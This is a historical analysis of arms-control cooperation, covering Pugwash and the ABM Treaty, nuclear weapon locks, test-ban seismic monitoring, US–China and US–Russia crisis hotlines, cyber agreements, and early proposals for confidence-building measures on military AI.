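Many Soviet scientists found this reasoning strange because defending one's own people seemed plainly moral. Rani reports that the head of the Soviet Pugwash delegation was deeply skeptical in January 1964 but more sympathetic later that year, after informal meetings with Americans. Soviet leaders took longer to accept the argument. Premier Kosygin angrily rejected it when Defense Secretary McNamara made it at a summit in June 1967.

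### Three days in Moscow

Doty's group met its Soviet counterparts in Moscow on December 28–30, 1967. Mikhail Millionshchikov, a vice president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, had hoped to hold such a meeting a year earlier but could not get clearance, according to *Soviets Invite US Scientists to Arms Control Meeting* (1967), a secret American report. The US government had already proposed official talks on missiles, but the Soviet government had not set a date. Before leaving, the American scientists met officials from the State Department and the arms control agency. The *Notes from Washington Meeting* (1967) record that almost all the group thought the most useful outcome would be to bring Soviet officials to the missile talks.

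Both delegations had close ties to their governments. The National Security Archive's *Participants in the December 1967 SADS conference in Moscow* lists Henry Kissinger, then a Harvard professor and White House consultant, on the American side. The Soviet side included Aleksandr Shchukin, a lieutenant general and deputy chief of the commission that oversaw Soviet weapons production. Observers, including a colonel general from the General Staff and a KGB colonel, sat in the back row and said nothing.

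According to the American minutes, the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *U.S.-Soviet Discussions*, Doty said that each side assumed the worst about the other's plans and often overreacted. George Rathjens, an American weapons analyst, said the United States was perhaps overreacting to Soviet defenses by putting several warheads on each missile. The engineer Anatoly Blagonravov was not persuaded. He said designers would keep making missiles more accurate and reliable whatever happened to defenses, though he conceded that defenses could affect how many missiles a country built. Shchukin agreed with him and repeated the Soviet view that improving defenses was moral.

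The Americans had also changed their position. In 1964 they had wanted to ban defenses alone, a proposal the Soviets had not thought worth analyzing. Jerome Wiesner, President Kennedy's former science adviser, brought a paper that accepted the Soviet preference for limiting offensive and defensive weapons together. Millionshchikov welcomed the shift. He said the destruction of the Second World War was still so vivid that his side could not have presented a ban on defenses alone to its public.

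Even so, Millionshchikov would not yet take the proposal to his government. If he recommended it to a Soviet leader, he would be examined like a student, and he did not want to face questions he could not answer. The two sides settled for a list of problems to study, such as how to weigh a defensive missile against an offensive one and what to do about other nuclear powers. Unofficial talks are slow in large part because a foreign colleague who has been persuaded must then defend the idea at home to people who never heard the original argument.

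The United States and the Soviet Union announced in mid-1968 that they would hold talks, and opened them in November 1969. In May 1972 they signed the ABM Treaty and an interim agreement on offensive missiles. The treaty allowed each country two defended sites, a limit they cut to one in 1974.

### Did the scientists change the outcome?

Political scientists call groups like Doty's epistemic communities, networks of experts who share methods and beliefs about cause and effect. Haas (1992), in the *Introduction* to a journal issue on the subject, argues that such experts can help governments work out their own interests when a problem is technical and uncertain. Adler (1992), in *The emergence of cooperation*, applies the idea to nuclear weapons. No two nuclear powers had fought a nuclear war, so leaders relied on theories rather than experience. An American community of strategists and scientists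 supplied the theories, and the practice of arms control grew out of them.

In *Unarmed Forces* (1999), the political scientist Matthew Evangelista argues that several Soviet participants used their personal or institutional ties to the leadership at key moments to press the case against missile defense. The physicist Frank von Hippel, in *Arms Control Physics*, likewise credits Millionshchikov and the fusion scientist Lev Artsimovich with helping to persuade their government.

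The opposing view, which has considerable merit, is that leaders' interests decided the matter and scientists supplied the wording. The idea of limiting defenses also reached Moscow through official channels. On January 16, 1964, the head of the American arms control agency suggested it to Ambassador Dobrynin over lunch, according to Dobrynin's memoirs, quoted in PIR Center's *Negotiations of the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty* (2024). Soviet leaders wanted an arms control success for its own sake, and they may have lost hope of building a defense that worked, in which case the treaty required them to give up little. Soviet officials later used the language of strategic stability, but as Rani points out, they could have adopted the Americans' terms simply to make negotiating easier.

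American motives were competitive as well. The National Security Archive's *The Secret History of The ABM Treaty, 1969-1972* explains that Nixon's officials valued the ABM Treaty because it could check the growth of Soviet strategic forces. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) argues more generally that states often negotiate limits on weapons to gain an advantage, so talks do not prove that anyone has accepted a cooperative theory.

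The main question is what Soviet leaders believed about their own technology. They needed a reason to give up a defense only if they still thought a useful one was possible, and in that case the scientists' argument is the best candidate. Rani considers it about equally likely that they still thought so or had lost hope. Almost no record survives of what the scientists told Soviet leaders, so it is hard to reach a firmer conclusion.

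Participants judged Pugwash differently depending on their audience. At the 1967 meeting the geochemist Aleksandr Vinogradov complained that governments had not carried out a single Pugwash proposal. Five years later, in a report written to justify continued state support, Millionshchikov credited Pugwash proposals with six treaties, including the ABM Treaty. Slides from the ICTP, a physics institute in Trieste, reproduce the report.

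A later episode gives somewhat better evidence of influence. By early 1987 Mikhail Gorbachev was refusing deep cuts in nuclear weapons unless President Reagan accepted limits on his missile defense program. The physicist Andrei Sakharov, newly back from internal exile, argued publicly that the program would never produce a militarily significant defense and that Gorbachev should pursue the cuts anyway. Two weeks later the Soviet leadership endorsed that view, according to Physics Today's *Sakharov, Gorbachev, and nuclear reductions*. Gorbachev had his own reasons to want to end the deadlock, but the government did change its bargaining position after an expert publicly opposed it.

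### Whose scientists were they?

Critics have long accused Pugwash of serving Soviet interests. *The Pugwash Connection*, on the website of the conservative activist Phyllis Schlafly, called the conferences a source of "disarmament propaganda" that promoted reductions only by the United States. *Article Review Forum No. 852* (Evangelista, Clavarino and colleagues, 2019) notes that Soviet hardliners accused Pugwash of serving Western imperialism.

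The charge against the Soviet participants is partly true. Their government chose who could attend, watched them and hoped to use the conferences to promote its foreign policy. The Americans were not fully independent either. Some kept in close touch with the White House, partly to impress their Soviet counterparts, and in the early 1960s the State Department barred members of one official advisory board from pursuing bilateral contacts through Pugwash.

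The Soviet scientists' ties to their government made the meetings useful for influencing policy. A Soviet physicist with no standing in Moscow could have spoken more freely, but nobody in the Kremlin would have listened. These ties also meant that the Americans could never be sure whether a Soviet colleague was giving a personal opinion or following instructions. The December 1967 minutes still suggest that the exchange was real, because the Soviets openly resisted the main American argument and the Americans adopted part of the Soviet one.

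### Locks on nuclear weapons

The second case involved permissive action links, locks that keep a nuclear weapon from working until someone enters a code held by higher authority. In the early 1960s the United States kept many nuclear weapons with NATO forces in Europe, and officials wanted locks to prevent "an Ally Seizing a Weapon" or "a Psychotic Attempt to Fire One" (phrases quoted by the National Security Archive). In The White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962), dated June 6, Kennedy ordered the locks for all nuclear weapons in NATO commands, whether American or allied troops held them.

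A description filed with the order, *NSAM 160*, shows that some of the equipment was simple. Longer-range missiles would get an electromechanical lock that needed a preset number. Bombs that technicians could not quickly refit would get a combination lock over the socket for an arming plug, which the bombs needed to go off. Troops would keep the plugs in safes that could destroy their contents.

That December John McNaughton, the Defense Department's general counsel, described the locks in a speech at an arms control conference at the University of Michigan. The speech was meant partly for the Soviet government. A Soviet officer who fired a missile without orders would endanger Americans, so the United States had an interest in Soviet locks too. It also wanted the Soviets to know that an unauthorized American launch had become less likely.

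McNaughton disclosed that the locks existed, what they were for and how they worked in principle. The government kept secret the codes, the circuits and how engineers built the locks into warheads. Those details could have helped a thief bypass a lock or a rival learn about warhead design, and Soviet engineers did not need them to build their own locks.

The Soviet Union eventually fitted blocking devices to its weapons, but there is little public evidence that it did so because of the American disclosure. Soviet leaders had always kept tight political control over their armed forces and had enough reason to want the devices anyway. The case therefore shows that a government can reveal a safety measure without giving up much, but it is much weaker evidence that a rival will copy the measure.

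### Seismometers near the test sites

By the 1980s the United States and the Soviet Union had argued for decades about whether they could verify a ban on underground nuclear tests. Seismometers thousands of miles away can record a large explosion, but the signal from a small one fades with distance, especially at high frequencies, and can be lost in background noise or mistaken for a minor earthquake. Instruments near the test site would solve much of this problem, but the Soviet government had long treated foreign inspectors as spies.

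On May 28, 1986, the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, signed an agreement with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to place three seismic stations around the main test site in each country. NRDC's *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project Status Report* (1986) says the project's purpose was to show that verification was no obstacle to a test ban. The project would also improve estimates of the size of explosions, which an existing treaty limited to 150 kilotons. The physicists Thomas Cochran and Evgeny Velikhov led the two sides.

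University researchers set up the first station in Kazakhstan on July 9, six weeks after the signing, according to *A New U.S.-U.S.S.R. Seismological Program*. American scientists took turns at the site in pairs. The stations had no nuclear explosions to record at first because the Soviet Union had stopped testing. In September 1987 the American and Soviet teams set off three large chemical explosions near the test site. They knew the size of each charge, so they could measure how strongly a blast of that size registered at each station.

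Access was uneven. The Los Angeles Times (1986) reported that US officials would not let Soviet scientists visit the equipment sites in America because they did not represent their government. But in *Soviets to monitor U.S. nuclear tests on site*, Velikhov said the project was unofficial because Washington had not proposed joint work.

Moscow plainly wanted publicity from the project. The Communist Party leadership assigned its propaganda department to promote it, with an interview with Velikhov in *Pravda* and a television report from a monitoring station. The Los Angeles Times' *UC San Diego Seismologists* reported that one of the American seismologists had "a strong suspicion" that the Soviets had motives other than science, but thought the team could still do valuable experiments. That seems right, because the American scientists ran the instruments themselves and did not need the Soviets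 to be sincere to get useful measurements.

The agreement showed that Moscow would admit foreign monitors close to one of its most secret sites. Its effect on policy is harder to judge. According to *It's Encouraging* in the Los Angeles Times, Soviet approval came shortly before the two governments agreed in principle to discuss verification. In 1988 each government measured a nuclear explosion at the other's test site, and in 1990 they signed new verification rules for the 150-kiloton limit. But they did not agree on a complete ban. *The Soviet-American project to monitor underground nuclear tests* (Amramina and Pilipenko, 2018) describes doubts about verification as partly a pretext for delay. The Reagan administration also held that the United States had to keep testing as long as it relied on nuclear weapons, an objection that better seismometers could not resolve.

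### Sharing safety without sharing capability

In all three cases, experts passed on something useful without making the other side's weapons more powerful. The transfers worked best where the safety technique could be separated from the weapon. A seismometer records an explosion without revealing how the bomb works, and a government can explain why a lock on a weapon is useful without disclosing how the lock is wired.

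Shared technology and knowledge often cannot be limited to their intended use. At the 1967 meeting in Moscow, a Soviet scientist pleaded for American computers for research. Wiesner had favored a freer export policy while in government, but he answered that advanced computers were an essential part of an ABM system. Even if the scientists had used the machines exactly as promised, the Soviet military could still have benefited from the know-how. Dialogues between AI scientists face a similar difficulty, since a detailed test for a dangerous ability can also show how to produce it.

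How states can share a safety technology also depends on its complexity. In *Keep your enemies safer*, Ding (2024) distinguishes basic safety devices, such as the early locks, from later systems that engineers cannot reproduce from a general description. To share the more complex systems, specialists must work together directly and trust each other enough to pass on practical knowledge without giving away secrets. The United States did this with Russia after the Cold War but held back from doing so with China in the 1990s.

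A technique can change how a government uses a weapon even if it reveals nothing about the weapon itself. Kennedy and his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, had stopped sending nuclear weapons to NATO allies in Europe, and resumed only once plans for locks on the weapons were under way. The locks made each weapon safer but also made it acceptable to station more weapons abroad. A rival that copied the idea could have reached the same conclusion about its own weapons.

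## American–Chinese hotlines and the cyber agreement, 1998 to 2023

The United States held back from sharing nuclear safety techniques with China in the 1990s, but tried to set up crisis channels with Beijing like those it had with Moscow. The two governments had no direct line in March 1996, when China fired missiles near Taiwan and the United States sent two naval battle groups. Admiral Joseph Prueher, who commanded American forces in the Pacific, later told a Chinese naval officer that he remembered wishing he had the officer's telephone number, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Military Contacts* (2014).

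### The lines and their rules

President Clinton announced a presidential hotline at his Washington summit with Jiang Zemin in October 1997. He said the line would make it easier "to confer at a moment's notice", in remarks reproduced by the USC U.S.-China Institute. The two foreign ministers signed the hotline agreement the following spring, and the presidents first used the line on May 25, 1998. Clinton called Jiang, and they talked for 40 minutes about India's nuclear tests, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Clinton to China* (1998).

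In January 1998 the American and Chinese defense ministries signed a maritime agreement, *Establishing a Consultation Mechanism to Strengthen Military Maritime Safety* (Department of Defense, 1998). Delegations led by an admiral or general would meet for two or three days a year to discuss safety at sea. Either side could propose a special meeting, but both had to agree to hold it. The agreement created no emergency line and, unlike the American–Soviet agreement of 1972, gave ships' captains no rules to follow.

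The two militaries got their own line ten years later. The Pentagon announced the Defense Telephone Link on February 29, 2008, after years of talks that Patterson describes in *Hotline to Link U.S.-Chinese Militaries*. Defense Secretary Robert Gates made the first call that April and congratulated his Chinese counterpart on a promotion, according to *Gates Tests Phone Connection with China* (2008).

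To arrange a call on the Defense Telephone Link, one defense ministry sends the other a written proposal that names the caller, the person it wants to reach, the reason and a time. It should normally give 48 hours' notice. In September 2015 the ministries added rules for emergencies in the *Military Crisis Notification Mechanism for Use of the Defense Telephone Link* (Department of Defense, 2015). During a crisis, either side may request a call without notice, and the other should accept or decline in writing within 24 hours. If the official requested is unavailable, the other side may offer someone else. These rules are voluntary. Even if both ministries follow them, arranging an urgent call could take a day, whereas the Washington–Moscow hotline delivered messages in about 15 minutes in 1967.

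The fourth arrangement dates from November 2014, when the ministries signed the *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Rules of Behavior* (Department of Defense, 2014) for encounters between their ships and aircraft. A 2015 annex added rules for aircraft that meet in the air. Crews should follow the rules "to the extent practicable when compatible with mission requirements", and pilots should avoid rude language and gestures. The Diplomat's *US-China Military Agreements Dodge Deep Differences* (2015) treats such wording as a way to avoid the real dispute, which was whether American forces should operate so close to China at all. Zhou (2015), an honorary fellow at the Chinese army's Academy of Military Science, was more hopeful in *A Good Beginning, But Only Halfway Done*. Zhou thought the memorandum put the two militaries on an equal footing, although China's lagged well behind.

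### Calls that China delayed

The table lists the best-documented attempts at contact. Some went through embassies or other ordinary channels because there was no hotline or nobody used it.

| Date | Attempted contact | Result |
|---|---|---|
| May 1998 | Clinton to Jiang, on India's nuclear tests | Worked |
| May 1999 | Clinton to Jiang, on the Belgrade bombing | Delayed almost a week |
| April 2001 | US ambassador to China's foreign ministry, on the Hainan collision | Delayed about 12 hours |
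| March 2009 | US military to Chinese military, on a confrontation at sea | Delayed about 24 hours |
| October 2020 | General Milley to General Li, on fears of an American attack | Worked |
| January 2021 | General Li to General Milley, on the same fears | Worked, eight days after China's request |
| August 2022 | US defense secretary and top general to their counterparts, on the Pelosi visit | No contact |
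| February 2023 | US defense secretary to China's defense minister, on the balloon | Refused |

On May 7, 1999, American aircraft on a NATO mission bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by mistake, killing three journalists and injuring more than 20 other people. Clinton wanted to tell Jiang that it was an accident and to get help with the crowds that had trapped the American ambassador in the embassy in Beijing, but he got no reply that weekend. The Los Angeles Times' *Hotline Between China, U.S. Runs Cold in Crisis* (1999) reports that on Monday Jiang spoke to Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, over the line between Moscow and Beijing. The White House spokesman told reporters that Clinton would talk "when President Jiang is ready".

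According to *Chinese and U.S. Presidents Held Phone Conference* (2000), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, Jiang took the call on the night of May 14. By then Clinton had apologized in public, written to Jiang and signed a condolence book, so Jiang can have learned little from the call. An American official called the wait "inexplicable" in testimony to Congress, published as the USC U.S.-China Institute's *The Effects on US-China Relations of the Accidental Bombing* (1999). The official also complained that Chinese state media had for several days held back reports of the American apologies. That delay probably mattered more than the missed call, because it left the crowds outside the embassy without the American explanation.

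The 2001 collision near the Chinese island of Hainan is the case with the best hour-by-hour record. At 9:07 a.m. on Sunday, April 1, a Chinese fighter and an American EP-3 surveillance plane collided about 65 miles off the island. The Chinese pilot, Wang Wei, died. The EP-3 landed at a Chinese base at 9:33, and soldiers detained its crew of 24. Prueher, by then ambassador in Beijing, spent the day phoning the foreign ministry, which would not take his calls. At about 9 p.m. the ministry summoned him urgently, as he recalls in The Wire China's *Eleven Days Part I* (2026). An official accused the Americans of ramming the fighter and demanded an apology and reparations.

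The Americans made their position public during those 12 hours. Tang Jiaxuan, China's foreign minister during the incident, complains in *Remembering the 2001 Airplane Incident Between China and the United States* (2009) that the US Pacific Command posted a statement at 3 p.m. Beijing time asking for the plane and crew back without mentioning the missing pilot, Wang Wei. China made its own announcement about 13 hours after the collision, blaming the United States, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China-U.S. Aircraft Collision Incident of April 2001* (2001). An earlier conversation might have led the Americans to mention Wang, and American officials later conceded to the Los Angeles Times that focusing only on their own crew may have been a mistake.

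An American officer first saw the crew around midnight on April 3, more than 60 hours after they landed. Prueher then made progress by dropping the argument about who had caused the collision. One of Jiang's aides had recommended two contacts close to Jiang for times when the foreign ministry might not pass on American views faithfully, and Prueher used them too. On April 11 he signed a letter saying the United States was "very sorry" about the pilot's death and about the plane's entry into Chinese airspace without verbal clearance. The crew left the next day.

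The Pentagon had suggested discussing the Hainan collision under the 1998 maritime agreement, which seemed suitable, but China refused and had its foreign ministry handle the talks. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* (Karson and Koh) counts Hainan among the unanswered calls on the leaders' hotline. The participants, however, describe ordinary calls from the U.S. embassy to the ministry, so the case is better evidence of Beijing's slow response than of the hotline's performance.

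In March 2009 Chinese vessels surrounded an American surveillance ship in the South China Sea and demanded that it leave. The US military called China on the Defense Telephone Link, which had been open for almost a year. "No one answered. It just rang," recalled Kristen Gunness, then an adviser to the head of the US Navy, in Fortune's *U.S. military called China on a crisis hotline* (2023). The two militaries did not speak until about 24 hours later.

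### Calls that worked

In October 2020, American intelligence suggested that Chinese leaders feared an attack by the United States before its presidential election. General Mark Milley, the top American military officer, called his Chinese counterpart, General Li Zuocheng, on October 30 to say that no attack was coming. The defense secretary had directed the call, and eight people sat in on it, according to Milley's testimony in Rev's *Gen. Mark Milley Testimony on Calls with China Transcript* (2021). Ruhl cites a report that Milley also promised to call Li in advance if the United States planned to attack.

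On December 31, 2020, China asked for another call. The two generals spoke on January 8, 2021, after a more junior American official held a preliminary call on January 6. Arranging the call took eight days even though both sides wanted it, but they may not have thought it urgent.

Milley's denial was close to what Fearon would call cheap talk, since a general planning a surprise attack would say the same thing. It may have been more believable because Milley and Li had already spoken in December 2019 and April 2020, according to memos described in CNN's *Memos from Milley Show Timeline of Communications* (2021). It may also have helped that Milley was answering a fear Beijing had in some sense already expressed. *Seatbelts for Speeders* (Freeman and McFarland, 2026) reports that unofficial contacts had carried Chinese worries to the Pentagon. But the public evidence that the calls calmed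 anyone in Beijing comes from the American side. China's request for a second call could mean that Li had found the first one useful or that he was still worried.

### Calls that China refused

Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in August 2022. Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin and General Milley tried and failed to reach their Chinese counterparts during the crisis. On August 5 China canceled talks between regional military commanders, the annual defense policy talks and the meetings under the 1998 maritime agreement.

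China did not formally suspend the Defense Telephone Link, but it canceled the defense policy talks and so stopped the main procedure for finding out why calls went wrong. Under the 2015 rules, officials were supposed to hold a meeting as part of those talks to review each year's calls and discuss the circumstances of every proposed call.

On February 4, 2023, an American fighter shot down a large Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States. Washington said it was for spying, and Beijing said it was for weather research. Within hours, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin asked for a call with China's defense minister, Wei Fenghe. Wei declined, and his ministry said that the United States had "not created the proper atmosphere" for dialogue. Because the balloon had already been shot down, Wei had little to gain from a call except perhaps a warning about what the Americans would do next.

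Washington also broke off contact during the 2023 balloon crisis, when Secretary of State Antony Blinken canceled a trip to Beijing. That November, President Biden and President Xi Jinping agreed to resume the military talks, and the two countries' top military officers spoke by video the next month.

### Why Beijing often stays silent

One explanation, which Prueher favors, is that nobody in Beijing is allowed to talk until the top leadership has decided what to say. Tang's memoir supports him. When Tang returned to Beijing on April 3, 2001, he learned that "the Center", meaning the party leadership, had already set the overall approach and the tactics. Freeman and McFarland add that junior officials who deal directly with a foreign government can face charges of foreign influence. David Sedney, who negotiated the Defense Telephone Link, told Fortune that Chinese staff answered test calls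 and accepted holiday greetings, but referred anything sensitive to their leaders and did not call back.

Central control explains delays of hours or days quite well. It does not explain why Jiang could speak to Yeltsin but not Clinton in 1999, or why Wei's ministry refused Austin's call and gave a political reason. The Los Angeles Times' *Talks Nearly Out of Control in Early Hours* (2001) reports that some Americans blamed the trouble in 2001 on a split between China's army and its civilian leaders. It also notes that the collision happened on a Sunday, when most government offices were closed. The Congressional Research Service found little sign of a split. Jiang and the foreign ministry took the lead, and the generals spoke later and no more harshly. Jiang also left on April 4 for a long-planned trip to Latin America, which he probably would not have done if he had feared losing control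 to the army.

China may also use silence to bargain. Kurt Campbell, a former American official responsible for Asia, argued in 2014 that China deters opponents by creating doubt, so the less the Americans understand its forces, the better. He also saw suspending military exchanges as a way to send messages or retaliate. The cancellations of August 2022 fit this account because China announced them as countermeasures. Freeman and McFarland point to Chinese strategists who describe a crisis as a chance to show resolve and gain leverage. They also observe that China often opens new talks on crisis communication after a crisis, which lets it offer better contact as a concession.

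If China uses silence as a bargaining tool, it has gained little from it. In 1999 the American apologies came before Jiang took the call. In 2001 China received a carefully worded letter, but the surveillance flights resumed on May 7, less than four weeks after the crew went home. China may still value silence as a way to show its own public that it will not be hurried, which does not require American concessions.

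Chinese writers object that crisis lines make risky American operations safer to conduct, a view that Freeman and McFarland sum up by comparing hotlines to seat belts for drivers who speed. Tang wrote that the Hainan collision only seemed accidental, because American surveillance flights had been growing more frequent and coming closer to China since the second half of 2000. He told Prueher that treating the collision as a technical matter was a mistake and that the flights had to stop. Agreeing on a better procedure for intercepting spy planes would have meant accepting that the flights would continue.

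Economists call this problem moral hazard, in which people who are protected from a risk take more of it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the United States flies 100 surveillance missions a year near Hainan and each has a 1% chance of a dangerous collision, for an average of one collision a year. If a hotline and rules of behavior halve the risk per flight, and the Americans respond by flying 200 missions, the average will still be one a year, and China will have twice as many surveillance flights off its coast.

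Hu Bo of Peking University, whom Freeman and McFarland cite, argues that China lacks the military parity with the United States that the Soviet Union had, so it cannot risk being as open. Wu Riqiang of Tsinghua University writes that Beijing prioritizes building its ability to retaliate and keeping it secret over reassurance. Chen Zhou of the Academy of Military Science told a Chinese army newspaper in 2011 that Western militaries see transparency as the way to build trust, while China's thinks trust has to come first.

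The moral hazard argument depends on whether danger restrains the Americans. The US military quickly resumed its flights in 2001, even though the crew had nearly died and the two sides had agreed on no new safety rules, which suggests that danger does not restrain them, or not much. Chinese strategists could answer that the flights might have increased even faster if they had carried no risk. There is no good public evidence to test that reply, but China probably gives up some safety by withholding a working hotline and gets little restraint in return.

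The call of October 2020 helps to separate these explanations. China's leadership was just as centralized then and just as wary of the Americans, but Li took the call. Unusually, Beijing thought an attack might be coming and wanted to know whether one was. In 1998 it had shared Clinton's concern about India. In 1999, 2001, 2022 and 2023 it saw itself as the injured party, and it delayed or refused contact. The pattern is clear, but it rests on a handful of cases known mostly from American officials, and calls that go smoothly rarely make the news. If Beijing stays silent whether it is angry, undecided or bargaining, American analysts can infer little from an unanswered call about what China will do next in a crisis.

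### The American–Russian cyber link

Governments faced many of the same problems with hacking, where a victim often cannot quickly tell who is responsible. In June 2013 Barack Obama and Vladimir Putin agreed on three links for such cases. The two countries' computer emergency teams would exchange technical data about malicious software. Officials could use the nuclear risk reduction centers, set up in 1987, to ask about attacks that seemed to come from the other country. The White House's cybersecurity coordinator would have a direct telephone line to a deputy secretary of Russia's Security Council.

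The best-known use of these links came during the 2016 American presidential election. US intelligence agencies had concluded that the Russian government was behind the theft and release of emails from Democratic Party organizations. Obama confronted Putin in person in September. On October 31, eight days before the vote, his administration sent a warning through the risk reduction centers. According to a December NBC News report, the administration told Moscow in the message that international law, including the law of armed conflict, applied in cyberspace.

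American officials saw no major attack on voting systems on election day, and some thought the warnings had helped. They may have, but Russia may never have planned such an attack. The release of stolen emails continued until the election, so the message did not end the operation that had prompted the earlier complaints. The link's designers had wanted a way to ask whether an attack was intentional, but by October 2016 the Americans believed they knew, so they used the link to make a threat. Its main advantage over an embassy for that purpose was probably that an unusual channel made the message look serious.

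### The Obama–Xi agreement

American companies had complained for years that Chinese hackers were stealing their designs and business plans. In May 2014 the Justice Department charged five Chinese military officers with hacking American companies, and China suspended a joint working group on cyber issues in response. By the summer of 2015 the Obama administration was preparing sanctions on Chinese companies that had profited from stolen secrets. Xi Jinping, who was due in Washington that September, sent a senior security official, Meng Jianzhu, ahead to negotiate.

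Obama and Xi announced the cyber agreement on September 25, 2015. Each government promised not to "conduct or knowingly support" the theft of trade secrets by hacking to give its companies a commercial advantage. The agreement did not cover ordinary espionage. In the largest intrusion of that period, hackers took the records of more than 21 million people from the US government's personnel office, and officials privately blamed China. The agreement did not prohibit this kind of theft, because its apparent purpose was intelligence rather than profit. The distinction suited Washington, which spied on foreign governments but said it did not pass secrets to American firms.

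The two governments also promised timely responses to each other's requests for help with investigations. Ministers would review how these requests were handled twice a year, and a hotline would let officials take a stalled request to a higher level. The ministers met in December 2015, and the hotline opened in 2016. Unlike the military lines, it was one on which officials had routine business to raise, such as requests for evidence about a particular server. There is little public evidence of how much they used it.

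### Did Chinese hacking fall?

The best-known measurement is in *Red Line Drawn* (2016), a report by the American security company FireEye. It covered 262 break-ins since early 2013 by 72 groups that FireEye suspected of working from China or for the Chinese state. Of the break-ins, 182 were on American networks and the rest were in 25 other countries. FireEye found that successful break-ins had fallen by about 90% in two years.

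The decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before Obama and Xi met, so the agreement cannot have started it. FireEye pointed to several other causes. Xi was reorganizing the Chinese military and bringing its scattered hacking units under central control, and his campaign against corruption made it riskier for officers to steal secrets for private clients. Security companies had also published detailed accounts of Chinese operations, beginning with a 2013 report that traced a large campaign to a military unit in Shanghai. The American indictments and the threat of sanctions had made the hacking more damaging politically. Break-ins also declined in other countries, as one would expect if the main causes were inside China.

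Still, American pressure probably contributed. Some of the steepest decline came in the summer of 2015, when sanctions were under discussion and Xi was preparing for his visit. The written promise probably mattered less than the threat that produced it, although it let Xi order a change without admitting to past theft.

It is also unclear how much hacking stopped. FireEye could count only the break-ins it detected, and it warned that the remaining groups had become more focused and were still succeeding. Over the same period, much of the work seems to have moved from military units to the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence agency, and its contractors, who were generally better at hiding. Some of the 90% drop may therefore reflect hacking that FireEye no longer saw. Another American company, CrowdStrike, reported in October 2015 that hackers it linked to the Chinese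 government had attacked several of its customers in the weeks after the agreement, starting the day after it was announced. Those customers were technology and pharmaceutical companies, whose secrets would be more useful to competitors than to spies.

The agreement weakened as relations worsened. The ministers met three times in 2015 and 2016, and the Trump administration held one meeting under a new name in October 2017. The trade war began in 2018. That November, Rob Joyce of the National Security Agency said that China was well outside the limits of the agreement, and in December the Justice Department charged two men with hacking dozens of companies in association with the Ministry of State Security. Chinese officials denied the accusations. The agreement gave neither side a way to verify the other's conduct and set no penalty for breaking it, so the main incentive to comply had been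 the threat of sanctions. Once the United States was imposing tariffs for many other reasons, China had less to lose by hacking. In August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, Beijing suspended cooperation with the United States against transnational crime.

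## First proposals and first official talks on AI, 2019 to 2025

The negotiators of the 1972 naval agreement had crewed ships and aircraft in mind. The agreement relies on crews reading each other's signals and on annual meetings where senior officers can complain about a captain's conduct. In March 2023 a Russian fighter over the Black Sea dumped fuel and flew in front of an American drone before a collision destroyed the drone. According to War on the Rocks' *Uncrewed but Confident* (2024), the fighter's maneuvers would have broken the 1972 agreement if the drone had carried a crew.

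### Rules for machines at sea and in the air

American researchers had been working on this gap for several years. In *The Future of Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Horowitz, Kahn and Mahoney argued that governments could manage competition over military AI with confidence-building measures like those of the Cold War. Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre then wrote a fuller list of measures, which the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published as *AI and International Stability* (2021). They offered the measures as ideas to examine, without endorsing any.

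Their most influential idea was an "international autonomous incidents agreement". States would agree on how their uncrewed ships and aircraft should behave near each other, share information about deployments in disputed areas, and consult through their militaries when something went wrong, possibly over a hotline. Precedents included the 1972 agreement and prize law, the old rules on which ships a warship or privateer could attack and how it had to treat their crews. Prize law applied to captains who, like uncrewed craft, were out of their governments' reach for long periods.

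Horowitz and Scharre proposed rules about a drone's outward behavior because limits on its software are very hard to verify. A rival can see whether a drone kept its distance, but cannot tell from outside how its software will make its next decision. They preferred rules that a state would only hurt itself by breaking. For example, each state could announce that its autonomous craft would fire back if attacked but never fire first. If every state did this, none would gain by shooting first. The arrangement still depends on each craft correctly detecting an attack. If one drone misidentifies a flare as a missile and fires, the other side's drone will fire back under the same rule.

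They also described how such rules collapsed in the First World War, when navies abandoned prize law because submarines had to surface to follow it, which exposed them to attack.

Other measures on the list also had drawbacks. States could publish how they test military AI, but a rival that learned to test better would also field weapons that worked better. A government would have to decide whether it feared reliable enemy drones more than accident-prone ones. States could also keep autonomous systems out of certain areas, but the most dangerous areas are usually disputed, and a state that kept its drones away might seem to be giving up its claim.

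Horowitz and Scharre suggested that humans should make every decision to launch nuclear weapons. That would rule out a "dead hand", a system that retaliates automatically if an attack kills the country's leaders. The Soviet Union reportedly had a partly automatic one called Perimeter. The case for such a system is that leaders who are sure of retaliation can wait when a warning is ambiguous. Horowitz and Scharre thought cheating on a human-control pledge would do others little harm, because most states would sign only if they already meant to keep humans in charge, but that reasoning also implies that the pledge would not change much.

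American officers had expressed similar views without any agreement in place. In September 2019 Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who headed the Pentagon's AI center, said he strongly favored using AI across the Defense Department but would pause before using it in nuclear command and control.

The National Security Commission on AI, an advisory body set up by Congress, took up several of these ideas two months after the CNAS paper. Its *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare* recommended talks with Russia and China that could lead to an autonomous incidents agreement modeled on the 1972 agreement. It also proposed "automated escalation tripwires", limits built into weapons to stop them from escalating a conflict in specified situations without a human decision.

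The commission opposed a ban on autonomous weapons because states had failed to define them after years of UN talks, and verifying a ban would mean letting foreign inspectors read a weapon's code at short notice. It suggested research into weapons that record their own operation in a way that lets inspectors spot-check the records and confirm that nobody has altered them. It also asked whether AI had a safeguard comparable to the locks on nuclear weapons, one that would not make a weapon much more powerful, but it did not know of any.

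The commission wanted the United States to state publicly that only humans could authorize the use of nuclear weapons, and to press Russia and China to say the same. Chinese participants in Track 2 talks had been hesitant about such a commitment, but there was some interest on the Chinese side in the broader idea. Zhou Bo, a senior colonel in the Chinese army, had argued in February 2020 for confidence-building measures that included military AI, citing the 1972 agreement as an example.

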